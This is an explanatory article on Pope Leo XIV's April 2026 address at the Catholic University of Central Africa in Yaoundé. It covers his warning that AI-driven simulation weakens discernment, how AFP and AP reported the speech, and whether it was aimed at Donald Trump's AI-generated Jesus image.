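# Pope Leo XIV's warning in Yaoundé about AI, truth and violence

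## What happened in Yaoundé on 17 April 2026?

On 17 April 2026 Pope Leo XIV spoke to students and professors at the Catholic University of Central Africa in Yaoundé, the capital of Cameroon. Most of the address was about universities, conscience, corruption and the duty to serve one's country. In two of its sixteen paragraphs, Leo discussed artificial intelligence (AI). He warned that when simulation becomes normal, people get worse at judging what is real, and that division and violence follow. He was halfway through a trip to four African countries. Cameroon's government had a disputed mandate, and its people had lived with a separatist war for almost nine years.

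### The pope and the journey

Leo, born Robert Francis Prevost in Chicago in 1955, is the first pope from the United States. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops' profile, *Pope Leo XIV*, lists a mathematics degree from 1977, the year he entered the Order of St. Augustine, a Catholic religious order. He then spent many years as a missionary in South America, according to L'Osservatore Romano's *Biography of His Holiness Leo XIV* (2025), and later ran the Vatican department for bishops. The cardinals elected him on 8 May 2025.

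The passage in Yaoundé returned to a subject Leo had linked to his papacy from the start. On 10 May 2025, two days after his election, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, the pope who responded to industrialization in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on the condition of workers. He said the Church now had to offer its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to AI, which he saw as a challenge to human dignity, justice and labor (USCCB, *Pope Leo*, 2025).

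Leo's African journey ran from 13 to 23 April 2026. He had thought of making Africa his first destination as pope, but went to Turkey and Lebanon first, according to *What Africa will remember from Pope Leo's visit* (Nyatundo, 2026). *Pope Leo's Apostolic Journey to Africa* (The Evangelist, 2026) puts the journey at more than 11,000 miles, 18 flights and 11 towns and cities. The route below follows the official schedule, *Apostolic Journey of Pope Leo XIV* (Holy See Press Office, 2026).

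| Dates in April | Country | Places | Some of the stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 | Algeria | Algiers, Annaba | Great Mosque of Algiers; Mass in the Basilica of Saint Augustine |
| 15–18 | Cameroon | Yaoundé, Bamenda, Douala | Peace meeting in Bamenda; open-air Mass in Douala; the university |
| 18–21 | Angola | Luanda, Muxima, Saurimo | Masses near Luanda and in Saurimo; the shrine at Muxima |
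| 21–23 | Equatorial Guinea | Malabo, Mongomo, Bata | A prison and an explosion memorial in Bata; Mass in Malabo |

AI was not among the trip's advertised themes. Catholic Connect's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reports that the Vatican's spokesman, Matteo Bruni, named peace, migration, the environment and young people when he presented the trip to journalists. AFP's *Prayers, calls for peace, Pope Leo's upcoming Africa tour* (2026) added corruption, inequality and dialogue between religions. Several stops had specific reasons. No pope had visited Algeria before, and Annaba is the city of Saint Augustine, after whom Leo's order is named. In Bata he was to pray for the victims of weapons depot blasts that killed more than a hundred people in 2021, and in Bamenda he was to pray for an end to what AsiaNews (2026) called "a forgotten war".

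### Cameroon at the time of the visit

Cameroon has about 29 million people. Half are under about 18, and some 29% are Catholic, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). President Paul Biya, who is 93, took office on 6 November 1982 and was still in office on the 44th anniversary in November 2026. According to allAfrica's *Cameroun* (2026), his succession was unresolved at that point, and the post of vice-president, which a constitutional reform had restored seven months earlier, was still vacant.

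The Constitutional Council declared that Biya had won another term in the election of 12 October 2025, with 53.66% of the vote. His main challenger, the former minister Issa Tchiroma Bakary, had already claimed victory and alleged fraud. Protests, some of them violent, broke out in several cities, and police and gendarmes responded with tear gas and live ammunition. Human Rights Watch's *Cameroon* (2025) gives three death tolls: 48 according to United Nations sources cited in the international press, 55 according to the opposition, and "several dozen" according to the communication minister. The government put the number of people detained at several hundred, while a group of defense lawyers put it at up to 2,000. One of those lawyers said the authorities had questioned a client, a 63-year-old engineer, about a voice message in which he urged relatives in a family WhatsApp group to vote for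 Tchiroma.

The war in the west is older. Britain and France divided the former German colony after the First World War. The French part became independent in 1960, and a smaller English-speaking part joined it a year later, according to RTÉ. English speakers now make up about a fifth of the population. In 2016 many of them protested against the government's decision to send French-speaking judges and teachers into their Northwest and Southwest regions, and security forces violently broke up the protests. Separatists declared an independent state, Ambazonia, in October 2017. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Cameroon* (2026), a dossier on the treatment of English speakers, collects reports of grave abuses by both sides since then. Armed groups have killed teachers, schoolchildren and people who defied their lockdown orders, while soldiers have executed suspected fighters and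 burned villages.

Estimates of the toll differ, even among those credited to the same think tank, the International Crisis Group. At the time of the visit, Michigan Public (2026) reported the group's figures as more than 6,000 dead and over 600,000 displaced, while RTÉ reported more than 6,500 dead and over half a million displaced. The Canadian board quotes an article Crisis Group published on 16 April 2026, which gives over 7,000 deaths and a million displaced. These are the best figures for the war as a whole because they are the most recent and come directly from the organization. The number of displaced people still sheltering in the two regions is a better measure of the current situation. ACAPS's *Cameroon* (2026) puts it at about 493,400 by September 2026, excluding people who have fled to Douala, Yaoundé or abroad.

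The fighting has eased since its worst years but is not close to ending. A monitoring report from Cameroon's agriculture ministry, MINADER (2026), records 676 incidents and 278 deaths in the two regions between January and March 2026, or about three deaths a day just before Leo arrived. In the same quarter, OCHA's *Cameroon* (2026), an update from the United Nations' humanitarian office, described kidnappings for ransom, villages emptied by attacks, and forced shutdowns that residents call "ghost towns". An alliance of separatist groups announced a three-day pause in fighting so that civilians and pilgrims could travel safely during the visit, but it brought no lasting peace. Xinhua's *4 civilians, 4 suspected separatists killed in Cameroon clashes* (2026) reported that on 27 October 2026 gunmen fired into a crowd in the village of Koshin and killed four people, and that troops then killed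 four of the suspected attackers.

Leo's listeners already knew what polarization and fear look like from their own war, which started over language, courts, schools and power five years before chatbots came into mass use.

### From the stadium to the campus

On 17 April, the pope was due to fly out by nine in the morning to Douala, the port city that is Cameroon's economic center. He celebrated Mass there on a field beside the Japoma stadium. The Vatican had expected as many as 600,000 people, and about 120,000 came. Cameroonian organizers suggested that closed roads and security restrictions had kept many away from the site, which was well outside the town. Some who attended had slept on the ground among mosquitoes. In a homily in French and English, Leo told the young not to "give in to distrust and discouragement" and said that their values were worth more than the riches of their land.

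After a private visit to a Catholic hospital, the Pope flew back to Yaoundé, where the meeting at the university was due to start at 17:30. *Catholic University* (Amabo, 2026), an article in the daily *Cameroon Tribune*, reports that he began by inaugurating a statue of Saint Augustine at the campus entrance. The rector, Thomas Bienvenu Tchoungui, welcomed him, and a song written for the occasion and several personal testimonies followed.

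Tchoungui also asked Leo to use his influence with the Cameroonian state so that the university could open a faculty of medicine and pharmacy. The university was building a teaching hospital that it would name after the pope. *Pope calls for curbing corruption through education* (O'Reilly, 2026) quotes the appeal and adds that students hoped for scholarships and better buildings. About a third of the doctors who graduate in Cameroon leave the country, according to the higher education ministry's figures for 2023. Leo addressed the same problem when he urged the students to stay and serve at home, a plea that took up more of that day's news coverage than AI did.

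The university belongs to the Church, and the region's bishops founded it through their joint association. It serves six countries, which Gussie's *'Form Leaders Dedicated to Serving the Common Good', Pope Leo XIV* lists as Cameroon, the Central African Republic, the Republic of the Congo, Gabon, Equatorial Guinea and Chad. It started with 135 students and now has more than 8,000, with over 1,000 teachers on more than ten campuses. Its motto is "In the service of truth and justice", and Leo built part of his address on it. The official text, in the Holy See Press Office's *Apostolic Journey of His Holiness Leo XIV* (2026), dates the founding to 1989 in one place and to "thirty-five years ago", which would be 1991, in another. The first is probably the year of the bishops' decision and the second the year teaching began.

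This audience explains some of the speech's emphasis. Leo was talking to people who train the region's priests, officials and managers, or who will soon become them, and he presented the danger from AI as a reason for their kind of education. He ended with a blessing and went back to the nunciature (the Vatican's embassy) for a private dinner. The next day he celebrated a last Mass at a Yaoundé airport and left for Angola.

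### What "artificial intelligence" covers here

Leo spoke of AI systems and of "digital environments" built to persuade, but did not name any product or company. At least three technologies fit that description, and they work differently.

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. Developers train it on an enormous amount of existing material until it can produce new material with the same patterns. If someone asks for a photograph of a flooded street, it produces a picture that looks like one. The flood need not have happened, and the image itself may not show whether it did.

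A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most of today's chatbots run on a large language model, a form of generative AI that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, one fragment at a time. Further training, much of it based on people's ratings of sample answers, makes the model's replies helpful and polite. Using a chatbot can feel like talking to a person. Leo did not use the word, but chatbots are the obvious example of the technology he worried about, which makes a real encounter seem unnecessary.

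Feed ranking, the automated choice of which posts a social media user sees first, was in wide use years before the current chatbots. For each post it could show, the platform's software estimates how likely the user is to click, comment, share or keep watching, and it puts the posts with the best scores at the top. Ranking only selects from what other people (or their AI tools) have posted, but it affects which of those posts reach a given person, so it is the most obvious possible cause when someone complains of living in a bubble.

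Keeping the three apart matters for judging the warning, because findings about ranked feeds may not apply to chatbots, and a flood of fake images could mislead people who never use a chatbot.

### How much a papal speech weighs

In his address to a university in Yaoundé, Leo quoted *Lumen Fidei*, an encyclical by his predecessor Francis, and two apostolic constitutions on higher education, *Ex Corde Ecclesiae* by John Paul II and *Veritatis Gaudium* by Francis. An address of this kind ranks well below the most solemn papal texts. Apostolic constitutions, which popes use mainly to lay down church law, rank near the top. Encyclicals, formal teaching letters usually meant for the whole Church and often for everyone else as well, are also among the weightiest documents a pope issues.

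The encyclical *Rerum Novarum* is widely credited with laying the framework for modern Catholic social teaching, as Crux's *Pope Leo says he chose name due to revolution of artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, and later popes marked its anniversaries in 1931 and 1991 with encyclicals of their own. A speech to one audience seldom has such lasting influence. The Yaoundé speech still counts as papal teaching, and Catholics owe it respect, but it defines no doctrine. Its rank also has no bearing on whether its factual claims are true, including the claim that chatbots or ranked feeds weaken people's judgment.

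The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, said Catholics should judge how seriously to take a papal statement by the kind of document it appears in, how often the pope repeats the point, and how he words it. The Yaoundé warning carries fairly little weight by the first test but more by the second, because Leo had been raising AI since his first week in office.

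## What did the pope say about AI, and how was it reported?

Leo XIV's address, in *Apostolic Journey of His Holiness Leo XIV in Algeria, Cameroon, Angola* (2026), is about 1,970 words long in the official English text, and roughly 220 of those words (11%) concern AI. It uses the phrase "artificial intelligence" once and the word "truth" fourteen times. Still, newspapers and broadcasters in many countries presented the speech as a warning about AI. Many of them relied on the news agency AFP, whose version differs from the official text in several places and whose most quoted sentence does not appear in the official English text.

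### The speech in order

Leo began with the purpose of a university, saying that students and professors should search for truth together, and quoted Francis on building a "culture of encounter". He said many people elsewhere seem to have lost their moral and spiritual bearings and to live as prisoners of "individualism, superficiality and hypocrisy". "Superficiality" is probably a loose translation. The Italian that Spuntoni quotes in *Leone XIV in Camerun* (2026) has *apparenza*, "appearance". The Holy See's Arabic version, *كلمة قداسة البابا لاون الرابع عشر في اللقاء مع العالم الأكاديمي* (2026), has "appearances", and a Croatian translation, *Susret sa sveučilišnim svijetom*, has a word for illusion. Those versions introduce the contrast between appearance and reality in the third paragraph, well before Leo mentions AI.

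Leo then argued that faith helps scientists by keeping them from settling for their own formulas. He drew on Francis and on John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century English cardinal who wrote *The Idea of a University*. He also asked African researchers to work across disciplines, countries and cultures.

The pope then turned to conscience. He said a nation's greatness does not depend only on its natural resources or the wealth of its institutions, because no society can flourish without "upright consciences, formed in the truth". He also placed discernment in the conscience, where people learn to seek freely what is true and right. So when he later said that simulation weakens discernment, he meant more than the ability to spot a fake.

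In the eighth paragraph Leo moved from morals to technology. He said the values that once guided community life were eroding in Cameroon as elsewhere, partly because of social change, economic pressure and politics. He did not list technology among the causes. He told young African Catholics not to fear "new things", a phrase that echoes the Latin title of *Rerum Novarum*, and said their university could train "pioneers of a new humanism" for the digital revolution. He then mentioned the damage that the search for raw materials and rare earths does in Africa.

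Leo discussed AI in the ninth and tenth paragraphs of his speech and did not mention technology again. He asked Catholic universities to prepare honest leaders and officials, then urged the students to serve at home. He recalled John Paul II's description of the Catholic university as "born from the heart of the Church" and praised Barthélemy Nyom, the rector for most of the 1990s. He said students needed spiritual guidance as well as professional training. He then asked the professors to set an example, and addressed his remarks on corruption to them. He ended with a call for humility, saying that everyone in a university is a fellow learner, whatever their age or post.

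The pope devoted about 100 words to migration, less than half as many as to AI. The word "corruption" appears in one ten-word sentence, and one other sentence is about how young people should become aware of the problem. Most of the address is about truth, conscience and the work of a university.

### How Leo worded the AI passage

Leo raised AI while speaking about education. He said that without a demanding education, people will mistake passive adaptation for competence and a loss of freedom for progress, and that this is "all the more true" as AI systems spread. He wanted graduates to have technical skills, but also to recognize "the logic behind economics" and the biases and forms of power that shape how people see reality.

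That last phrase is puzzling in English. The Arabic version, the Croatian translation and Poland.us' *Pope at Catholic University*, a report in English, refer instead to economic logic, which makes better sense because Leo probably meant the commercial interests behind the systems. Some of his listeners may one day build such systems. According to Icam (2026), a French engineering school that has a joint institute with the university, the rector emphasized the institute's training of engineers when he presented the university to the pope.

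Leo then described digital environments "structured to persuade", which make real encounters seem unnecessary. In them, he said, other people lose their otherness and relationships shrink to "functional responses". He told the students, "you, however, are real persons!" and quoted the line in Paul's Letter to the Romans about creation groaning and suffering.

The tenth paragraph is about simulation and mentions neither AI nor computers. Leo said that when simulation becomes the norm, discernment weakens and people's social ties close in on themselves. People then live in bubbles, feel threatened by anyone who is different and get out of the habit of meeting and talking. He then said, "In this way, polarization, conflict, fear and violence spread." The words "in this way" refer to the whole sequence. He ended the paragraph by saying that people risk more than error, because their relationship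 with truth itself is changing.

### The untraced sentence

AFP's report instead gave prominence to Leo's warning that the challenge of these systems "is greater than it appears", because it goes beyond the use of new technologies to "the gradual replacement of reality by its simulation". The Nigerian broadcaster Channels TV ran the report as *Pope Condemns Use Of AI To Fuel ‘Polarisation, Conflict, Fear and Violence’* (2026). RTHK (2026) in Hong Kong carried the same quotations, as did outlets in the Philippines, South Africa, Kenya and Malaysia.

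The official English text does not contain the sentence. The Croatian translation also lacks it, but this is weak evidence because that translation omits other lines too, including the ones about bubbles. *Pope Leo tells African students AI revolution risks changing ‘our very relationship’* (Mares, 2026), a report from Yaoundé for the Catholic agency OSV News, quotes the whole tenth paragraph and has no such sentence before it. Two other reports, one on Poland.us and one republished by ASEACCU, an association of Catholic universities in Asia, follow the AI passage in order and go straight from Leo's remark about real people to the point about simulation becoming the norm. All of these reports may rest on the text that the Vatican gave out, so they can't be treated as independent evidence.

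AFP probably didn't invent the sentence. In the official text, Leo starts to talk about simulation without first introducing the idea, which AFP's sentence would do. The sentence also resembles things he had said before. In a papal message that the Holy See (2026) published on 24 January, one section has an Italian heading that means "simulation of relationships and of reality".

AFP also seems to have used more than one text. Its quotation beginning "In this way" matches the official English word for word, apart from British spelling in some outlets. Its quotation on corruption has "needs to be freed" where the official text has "must be freed", and looks like a separate translation, perhaps from French. The Arabic version cites Newman from a French edition, which suggests that the Vatican drafted the speech in French, or at least translated it into Arabic from French. The Holy See's *Speeches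 2026 April* (2026) lists the address in eight languages, including French and Italian.

So the sentence may have been in a French or Italian text but left out of the English one. Leo may also have added it aloud, or AFP may have taken it from an advance copy that the Vatican later changed. AFP's story is datelined Douala, so its reporter is a little less likely to have heard an improvised remark in Yaoundé, but could have followed a broadcast. The French text, the Italian text or a recording could settle the question. For now the sentence remains untraced, so it is safer to credit it to AFP's report than to the official text.

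Even if Leo did say the untraced sentence, AFP's editing changed his argument. Channels TV prints that sentence and "In this way…" as one continuous quotation, so violence seems to follow directly from the replacement of reality. The quotation leaves out the weakened judgment, the bubbles, the fear of people who are different and the lost habit of dialogue, which are the steps a skeptical reader would most want to check.

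### Misuse of AI, or an effect of it?

The AFP story on Channels TV opens with the pope warning against "the use of AI to fan" polarization, conflict, fear and violence, which implies that someone is using AI this way. *Pope condemns use of AI to fuel conflict, fear* (2026), in Kenya's The Standard, repeated the phrase two days after the speech. News Central TV's *Pope Warns of AI Risks, Mining Impact* went further, reporting that Leo argued AI "is increasingly being used" to fuel polarization.

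The headline on AFP's story had the same slant. The Philippine Daily Inquirer in Manila and eNCA in South Africa both ran the story under the headline *Pope slams AI abuse after Trump's Jesus post*, so AFP probably wrote it. The article was more careful and said the AI boom "could fuel" conflict, fear and violence, which is much closer to what Leo said.

In the official text, Leo described what happens to people who spend their lives in certain digital environments. He still found fault with the technology, since somebody has to build an environment that is "structured to persuade", and he wanted students to recognize the power and money behind it. But nobody in his account sets out to stir up violence, and the harm he described could reach people even if no user or developer wanted conflict. If AFP's first line were right, the obvious remedy would be to stop propagandists, but on the official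 wording that would leave most of the problem in place.

AFP also softened the speech's one piece of encouragement about technology by writing that Leo "conceded" that young Catholics must not be afraid of new things. In the official text, he said this first, as advice rather than a concession, and then invited the university to lead the way.

### Corruption and the mining industry

AFP departs further from the official text in reporting the corruption remark. It quotes the remark almost word for word but places it in a different context.

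| | AFP, as Channels TV printed it | Official English text |
|---|---|---|
| Leo's words | "Africa needs to be freed from the scourge of corruption" | "Africa, indeed, must be freed from the scourge of corruption" |
| Whom he was addressing | AFP does not specify | Professors |
| What he was talking about | A "graft-riddled mining industry" | Teachers as role models for their students |
| What follows | Foreign powers, China above all, profit while local people suffer | The young should learn to reject corruption from teachers of integrity |

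Six paragraphs separate the corruption remark from the sentence on raw materials and rare earths. Leo did not mention mining when he spoke about corruption, and he did not mention China anywhere in the speech. A reader of AFP's story could easily think he had accused Chinese mining companies of bribery.

AFP may have been thinking of the rest of the trip. According to the Associated Press (AP) story in Newsday, Leo had already demanded in front of President Biya that Cameroon break the "chains of corruption". Mares reports that the remark at the university drew spontaneous cheers and applause, so the audience may also have heard more in it than advice on teaching. Still, the remedy Leo proposed on campus was honest teachers. O'Reilly's headline for Rome Reports, about curbing corruption through education, conveyed this far better.

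### What each outlet put first

AP's story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also ran, covered different subjects from AFP's. It led with migration and corruption, and reported on the Mass in Douala as well as the university. AI appears only in the last two paragraphs, under a subheading about staying at home and humanizing AI. The story does not include the untraced sentence, and its short summary of the pope's remarks about bubbles follows the official text fairly closely.

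AP's report had its own slant, though. It wrote that Leo had urged the young to resist "the temptation to migrate", and explained that the brightest leave instead of fighting corruption at home. In the official text, Leo called the wish to migrate "understandable" and invited students "first and foremost" to serve their country. He did not forbid them to leave or connect emigration with corruption. Aleteia's *Africa, education, living in bubbles, and hope* (2026) also reported that he had urged students not to emigrate. The Irish site Gript opened with the same theme and wrote that African youth "should resist" the tendency to move abroad.

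Catholic outlets gave more space to truth and conscience. National Catholic Register's *Pope Tells Catholic University Students in Cameroon to ‘Search for Truth’* (2026) began with Newman and put AI in the line below the headline. Spuntoni, writing for an Italian Catholic daily, called the address one of the most profound of the African journey and used a sentence about truth as the headline. That article mentions the digital revolution but not AI. Mares opened with the risk that AI will change people's relationship with truth. The report that ASEACCU republished put the AI passage under the subheading "Avoid living in bubbles".

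In the *Cameroon Tribune*, Amabo opened with the pope's call for students to use their knowledge for the common good, then turned to the values that professors should pass on. Amabo included the fight against corruption among those values, which is closer to the official text than AFP's line about mining. The account of the migration passage is less accurate, because it attributes to the pope a claim he did not make, that similar chances of success exist in almost every nation.

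Cameroonian coverage did discuss AI, however. Journal du Cameroun's *Pope Leo XIV in Cameroon* covered the whole day, including the Mass, the hospital visit and the university, and said that "a significant portion" of the address was about AI and the digital revolution. The AI passage makes up 11% of the speech, or about 16% with the sentences on the digital revolution and its harms. That is more than a passing remark, though most of the speech was about other subjects. The article also explained that Leo wanted universities to strengthen students' discernment, which AFP's reports left out.

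People's impression of the speech abroad therefore depended heavily on which agency supplied their newspaper or broadcaster. Audiences in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa got the same AFP account as those in Hong Kong and Manila, so the split was not between Africa and the rest of the world. AFP's account presented the speech as being about AI, and some versions included an attack on mining. AP readers learned that Leo had asked young Africans to stay and fight corruption, and may have stopped reading before the part about AI. Neither group would have guessed that most of the address was about how a Catholic university should educate people.

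AFP's coverage also presented the speech as part of a quarrel with Donald Trump. The Sun Malaysia ran the story under the headline *Pope warns AI risks conflict and violence amid Trump feud*, with a summary that wrongly called Trump a former president. Outlets in Manila and South Africa used a headline saying that Leo had spoken out "after" Trump's post, which is the correct order of events but suggests that the post was his reason for speaking. The official text of the speech does not mention Trump, the United States or any AI-generated image.

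## Was the warning aimed at Donald Trump?

The warning was probably not aimed at Trump. AFP presented the Yaoundé speech as part of a quarrel between Leo and the US president, which had started over the war with Iran. It turned personal five days before the speech, when Trump insulted the pope online and then posted an AI-generated picture in which he looked like Jesus. But Leo named no politician in Yaoundé, he had been raising similar worries about AI since 2025, and he probably had most of the text before the picture appeared. The timing of the text is an inference, because when Leo complained to journalists that people were reading his speeches as replies to Trump, he gave a drafting date only for a different speech.

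### From the war with Iran to a personal attack

Leo had spoken against the US-Israeli war with Iran for at least two weeks before Trump criticised him. On 29 March, Palm Sunday, he told the crowd in St Peter's Square that nobody can use Jesus to justify war and that God "does not listen to the prayers of those who wage war", citing a verse from the Book of Isaiah about hands full of blood. Cuda (2026), in *Hot Type*, described the pope as "throwing haymakers at Donald Trump" and reported that he had also called the war "atrocious". Cuda's column is openly hostile to Trump, but it is dated 4 April, so some people were already treating the pope's words on war as an attack on the president more than a week before Trump said anything about him.

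On 7 April Leo, the first American pope, became more specific and encouraged the faithful to contact their representatives in Congress and demand an end to the war. A general appeal for peace could have been meant for any government, but this request could only be meant for Americans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the comment remarkable in an analysis later that month, and reported that Leo had criticized Trump directly before reaching Africa.

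Trump responded just before Leo left for Algeria. In an online post, he called the pope "WEAK on Crime" and "terrible for Foreign Policy". He also wrote that he did not want a pope who thinks it is "OK for Iran to have a Nuclear Weapon", as Good Morning America (2026) reported. Opposing the war, as Leo had in the remarks described above, does not mean accepting an Iranian nuclear weapon.

The pope later said the attack came on the first day of his trip, Monday 13 April. AFP's account places the attack before the AI picture, which Trump posted late on Sunday 12 April, Washington time. Both accounts can be true if the attack came on Sunday night in the United States, when it was already Monday in Rome.

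In his official greeting on the flight to Algiers, Leo spoke about Saint Augustine, peace and reconciliation and did not mention Trump, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Greeting of the Holy Father to Journalists During the Flight to Algiers* (2026). When reporters raised the subject, he said that he had "no fear of the Trump administration", that he was not a politician and that he did not intend to debate the president. Catholic News Service's *Following Trump's critical post, Pope Leo continues his plea for peace* calls this unusual candor.

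Weissert, Boak and Winfield (2026) reported that Trump refused to apologize the same day. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, told the pope to "stick to matters of morality". Vance assumed that war is not a moral matter, but Leo plainly thought it was.

### The picture Trump posted

The picture appeared on Truth Social, Trump's own social media platform. It showed him in flowing white and red robes, with one hand on a sick man's forehead and light shining from the other. The picture also included a nurse, with an American flag, the Statue of Liberty and other national symbols in the background. Christian Today's *Trump deletes Christ-like AI image after backlash* described several figures in the clouds above, one of them winged, with three horns and descending from the heavens. Washington Examiner's *Trump deletes photo depicting himself as Jesus after backlash* (2026) pointed out that a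 figure in the background wore a hat with jumbled letters, a typical mistake of image generators.

Trump removed the post late Monday morning, after more than 12 hours, so he must have posted it before midnight. He said he had posted the picture himself, but it is not clear who made it. The White House did not immediately answer questions about his intent. Trump did not explain why he had taken the post down, according to Camino Gonzalez (2026), in *Trump posts and then deletes Jesus-like AI image of himself*.

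Trump told reporters at the White House that afternoon, "I thought it was me as a doctor," and said the image had to do with a Red Cross worker. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says he shared AI Jesus image* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "only the fake news could come up with" the comparison to Jesus. His explanation is weak, because the image shows him in robes, healing with light from his palms, and Christian Today found no sign of a Red Cross worker in it. Still, only Trump can know what he believed when he posted it.

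Many of the first people to object were on Trump's own side. Megan Basham, a prominent conservative Protestant writer, wondered whether the president was trying to be funny or was "under the influence of some substance". She called the post "OUTRAGEOUS blasphemy" and said he should take it down and ask the American people, and then God, for forgiveness, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Kangmin Lee, a Christian influencer, also called it blasphemy. The Washington Times (2026), a conservative newspaper, attributed the backlash to the Christian right, and Channels TV's *Trump Deletes AI Image After Blasphemy Outcry* (2026) described the critics as among Trump's biggest backers. So the complaints did not come mainly from Catholics defending the pope, and might well have come even if Trump had never mentioned him.

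Axios' *Christians condemn Trump post depicting him as Jesus-like figure* (2026) noted that earlier AI images from Trump had also upset Christians. The best known, which he posted in early May 2025, shows him in the white robes of a pope. Pope Francis had died less than two weeks before, and the cardinals were about to meet in the conclave that elected Leo.

Basham and Lee objected to the picture as irreverent, and neither accused Trump of trying to pass it off as a photograph. It shows a horned figure coming down from the clouds while the president heals a patient, so hardly anyone could have thought it was real. The warning in Yaoundé, by contrast, was about artificial things that people come to treat as real.

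### "A handful of tyrants"

Leo flew to Bamenda, in the English-speaking Northwest region, on Thursday 16 April. Crowds filled the roads along his route, overjoyed that a pope had come to a region whose war gets little attention elsewhere. A meeting in the cathedral brought together a traditional chief of the Mankon people, a Presbyterian leader, an imam and a Catholic nun, according to Fortune (2026).

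Two sentences from his address were reported around the world. In one he said "woe to those who manipulate religion and the very name of God" for military, economic or political gain. In the other he said the world was "being ravaged by a handful of tyrants" but held together by a multitude of supportive brothers and sisters. He also spoke of "masters of war" who ignore the billions of dollars spent on killing while there is no money for healing and education.

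Much of the official text, published by the Holy See Press Office, concerns Bamenda. The "woe" comes just after Leo praised local Christian and Muslim leaders for founding a peace movement to mediate between the two sides. Later he repeated the imam's point that people should thank God the crisis had not become a religious war. The condemnation of people who misuse God's name falls between those two remarks, so it makes sense as a comment on Cameroon. The line about weapons does too, since Leo went on to say that those who rob "your land" of its resources generally put much of the profit into arms.

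The local reading does not explain all of Leo's words, though. He said tyrants were ravaging "the world", and separatists in western Cameroon do not spend billions of dollars. He was clearly talking about powerful governments as well, but he did not say which ones. "A handful" means more than one, and listeners in Bamenda could have thought of their own president, Biya, who had heard Leo condemn corruption the day before. AFP noted that Leo named neither Biya nor Trump.

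Many journalists still connected the speech with Trump. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope Leo decries world ravaged by ‘tyrants’ following Trump’s insults* (2026) did so in its headline, although its summary said that the pope had not named the president. RTÉ's *Pope Leo decries 'handful of tyrants' ravaging the world* (2026) called the remarks unusually forceful and said they came days after Trump's attack. Like AFP's headline on the AI speech a day later, this wording gives the right order of events but suggests that the earlier event caused the later one.

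Trump soon responded that the pope needed to understand the realities of a "nasty world", according to the AFP story published by the South African channel eNCA. By then the exchange looked like a debate, even if Leo had not intended one.

### What Leo told journalists on the way to Luanda

On Saturday 18 April, the day after the AI speech, Leo spoke to the journalists on his plane to Angola. He said that "a certain narrative" about the trip had not been accurate in all its aspects, because of the political situation that Trump's comments had created, and that most of what people had written since was "commentary on commentary". As "just one little example", he said he had prepared the talk for the peace meeting two weeks earlier, well before the president commented on him, yet people took it as an attempt to debate Trump again, "which is not in my interest at all". The quotations are from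 the Holy See Press Office's official transcript.

Several outlets reported more than that. GMA News in the Philippines and the German broadcaster DW both paraphrased Leo as saying that the comments about tyrants "were not aimed at Trump". A Catholic News Service headline, *Peace appeals in Africa were not aimed at Trump, pope says*, extended this to his peace appeals in general. In the transcript, Leo says when he wrote the speech and that he did not want a debate, but he does not say whom he had in mind.

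Leo wrote about tyrants around 4 April, two weeks before the flight. Trump had not yet insulted him, so the insult can't have been the reason. Leo may still have been thinking of Trump, among others, when he wrote about leaders who wage war, because he was already criticizing Trump's war. He had given his Palm Sunday homily by then, and within days he would ask Americans to lobby Congress.

An early draft can also change. The published Bamenda address refers to what the archbishop, a Sister Carine and the imam said at the meeting. They may well have sent their remarks to the Vatican in advance, as people who speak before a pope often do, so the references don't contradict Leo. But they show that the final version was closely fitted to the occasion.

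Vatican media made a broader claim than the pope did. A Vatican Media report in Independent Catholic News' *Pope* says he clarified that "his speeches", in the plural, were prepared weeks in advance. Another account of the flight, in Chicago Catholic (2026), says Leo considered the matter closed from the first day, even though Trump and Vance kept commenting. Aleteia (2026) stressed that he had spoken about the attack only on the Monday morning, and only because reporters asked. America Magazine, a Jesuit publication, wrote that he had completed all his words on war and peace many days before Trump's post. That claim, if correct, covers Bamenda and perhaps the Masses, but not obviously a lecture on universities and AI.

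When Leo mentioned the university on the plane, he talked about the new monument to Saint Augustine and said nothing about AI, the picture or the way AFP had linked the two. AFP's story was less than a day old, and he may not have seen it.

Vance welcomed the remarks and wrote on X that he was "grateful to Pope Leo for saying this", the Oregon television station KTVZ reported. He blamed the media for stirring up conflict, though he himself had criticized the pope a few days before.

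Not everyone accepted the explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer argued in an analysis on 20 April that Leo was "trying to have it both ways", since he was preaching about a local war but had also been talking about Trump a lot. Massimo Faggioli, a theologian at Trinity College Dublin, told the newspaper that Leo was trying "to de-escalate a very dangerous situation", because the Vatican needs the United States if there is to be any hope of peace. If Faggioli is right, Leo had a diplomatic reason to play down the dispute that day. His statement about the drafting date could still be true, and there is no evidence against it, but he was a party to the dispute.

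### Does the picture explain the AI speech?

The first argument for a link is the timing. Leo talked about AI, simulation and truth on Friday, four days after Trump, the president of his own country, had deleted an AI picture and given an implausible account of it. In Yaoundé the pope said that people risk "a transformation in our very relationship with truth". A reporter who had spent the week on Trump and the pope could easily hear that line as a comment on the news. Leo kept the line even though he must have known that some people would hear it that way.

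AFP's framing is weak evidence that the warning was aimed at Trump. Its story says the latest warning "comes as Trump faces a backlash", which again describes only the timing. It quotes nobody, from the Vatican or elsewhere, as saying that the picture had prompted the warning. AFP also tied the pope's remark on rare earths to Trump by calling their extraction a cornerstone of his administration's approach to Africa, but Leo had named no government. The same article puts China first among the foreign powers that profit from African mining, so the remark would be an odd way to single out Trump.

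The content of the speech is a poor match for Trump's picture. In the AI passage, Leo described digital environments that make real encounters unnecessary, where people slowly lose the habit of dealing with anyone unlike themselves. Trump's picture didn't replace any encounter, and people needed no special discernment to see that it was artificial. Leo also said nothing about politicians who use AI, religious images or blasphemy. These would have been obvious subjects if he had wanted to rebuke Trump for posing as Christ, and he had a sympathetic audience.

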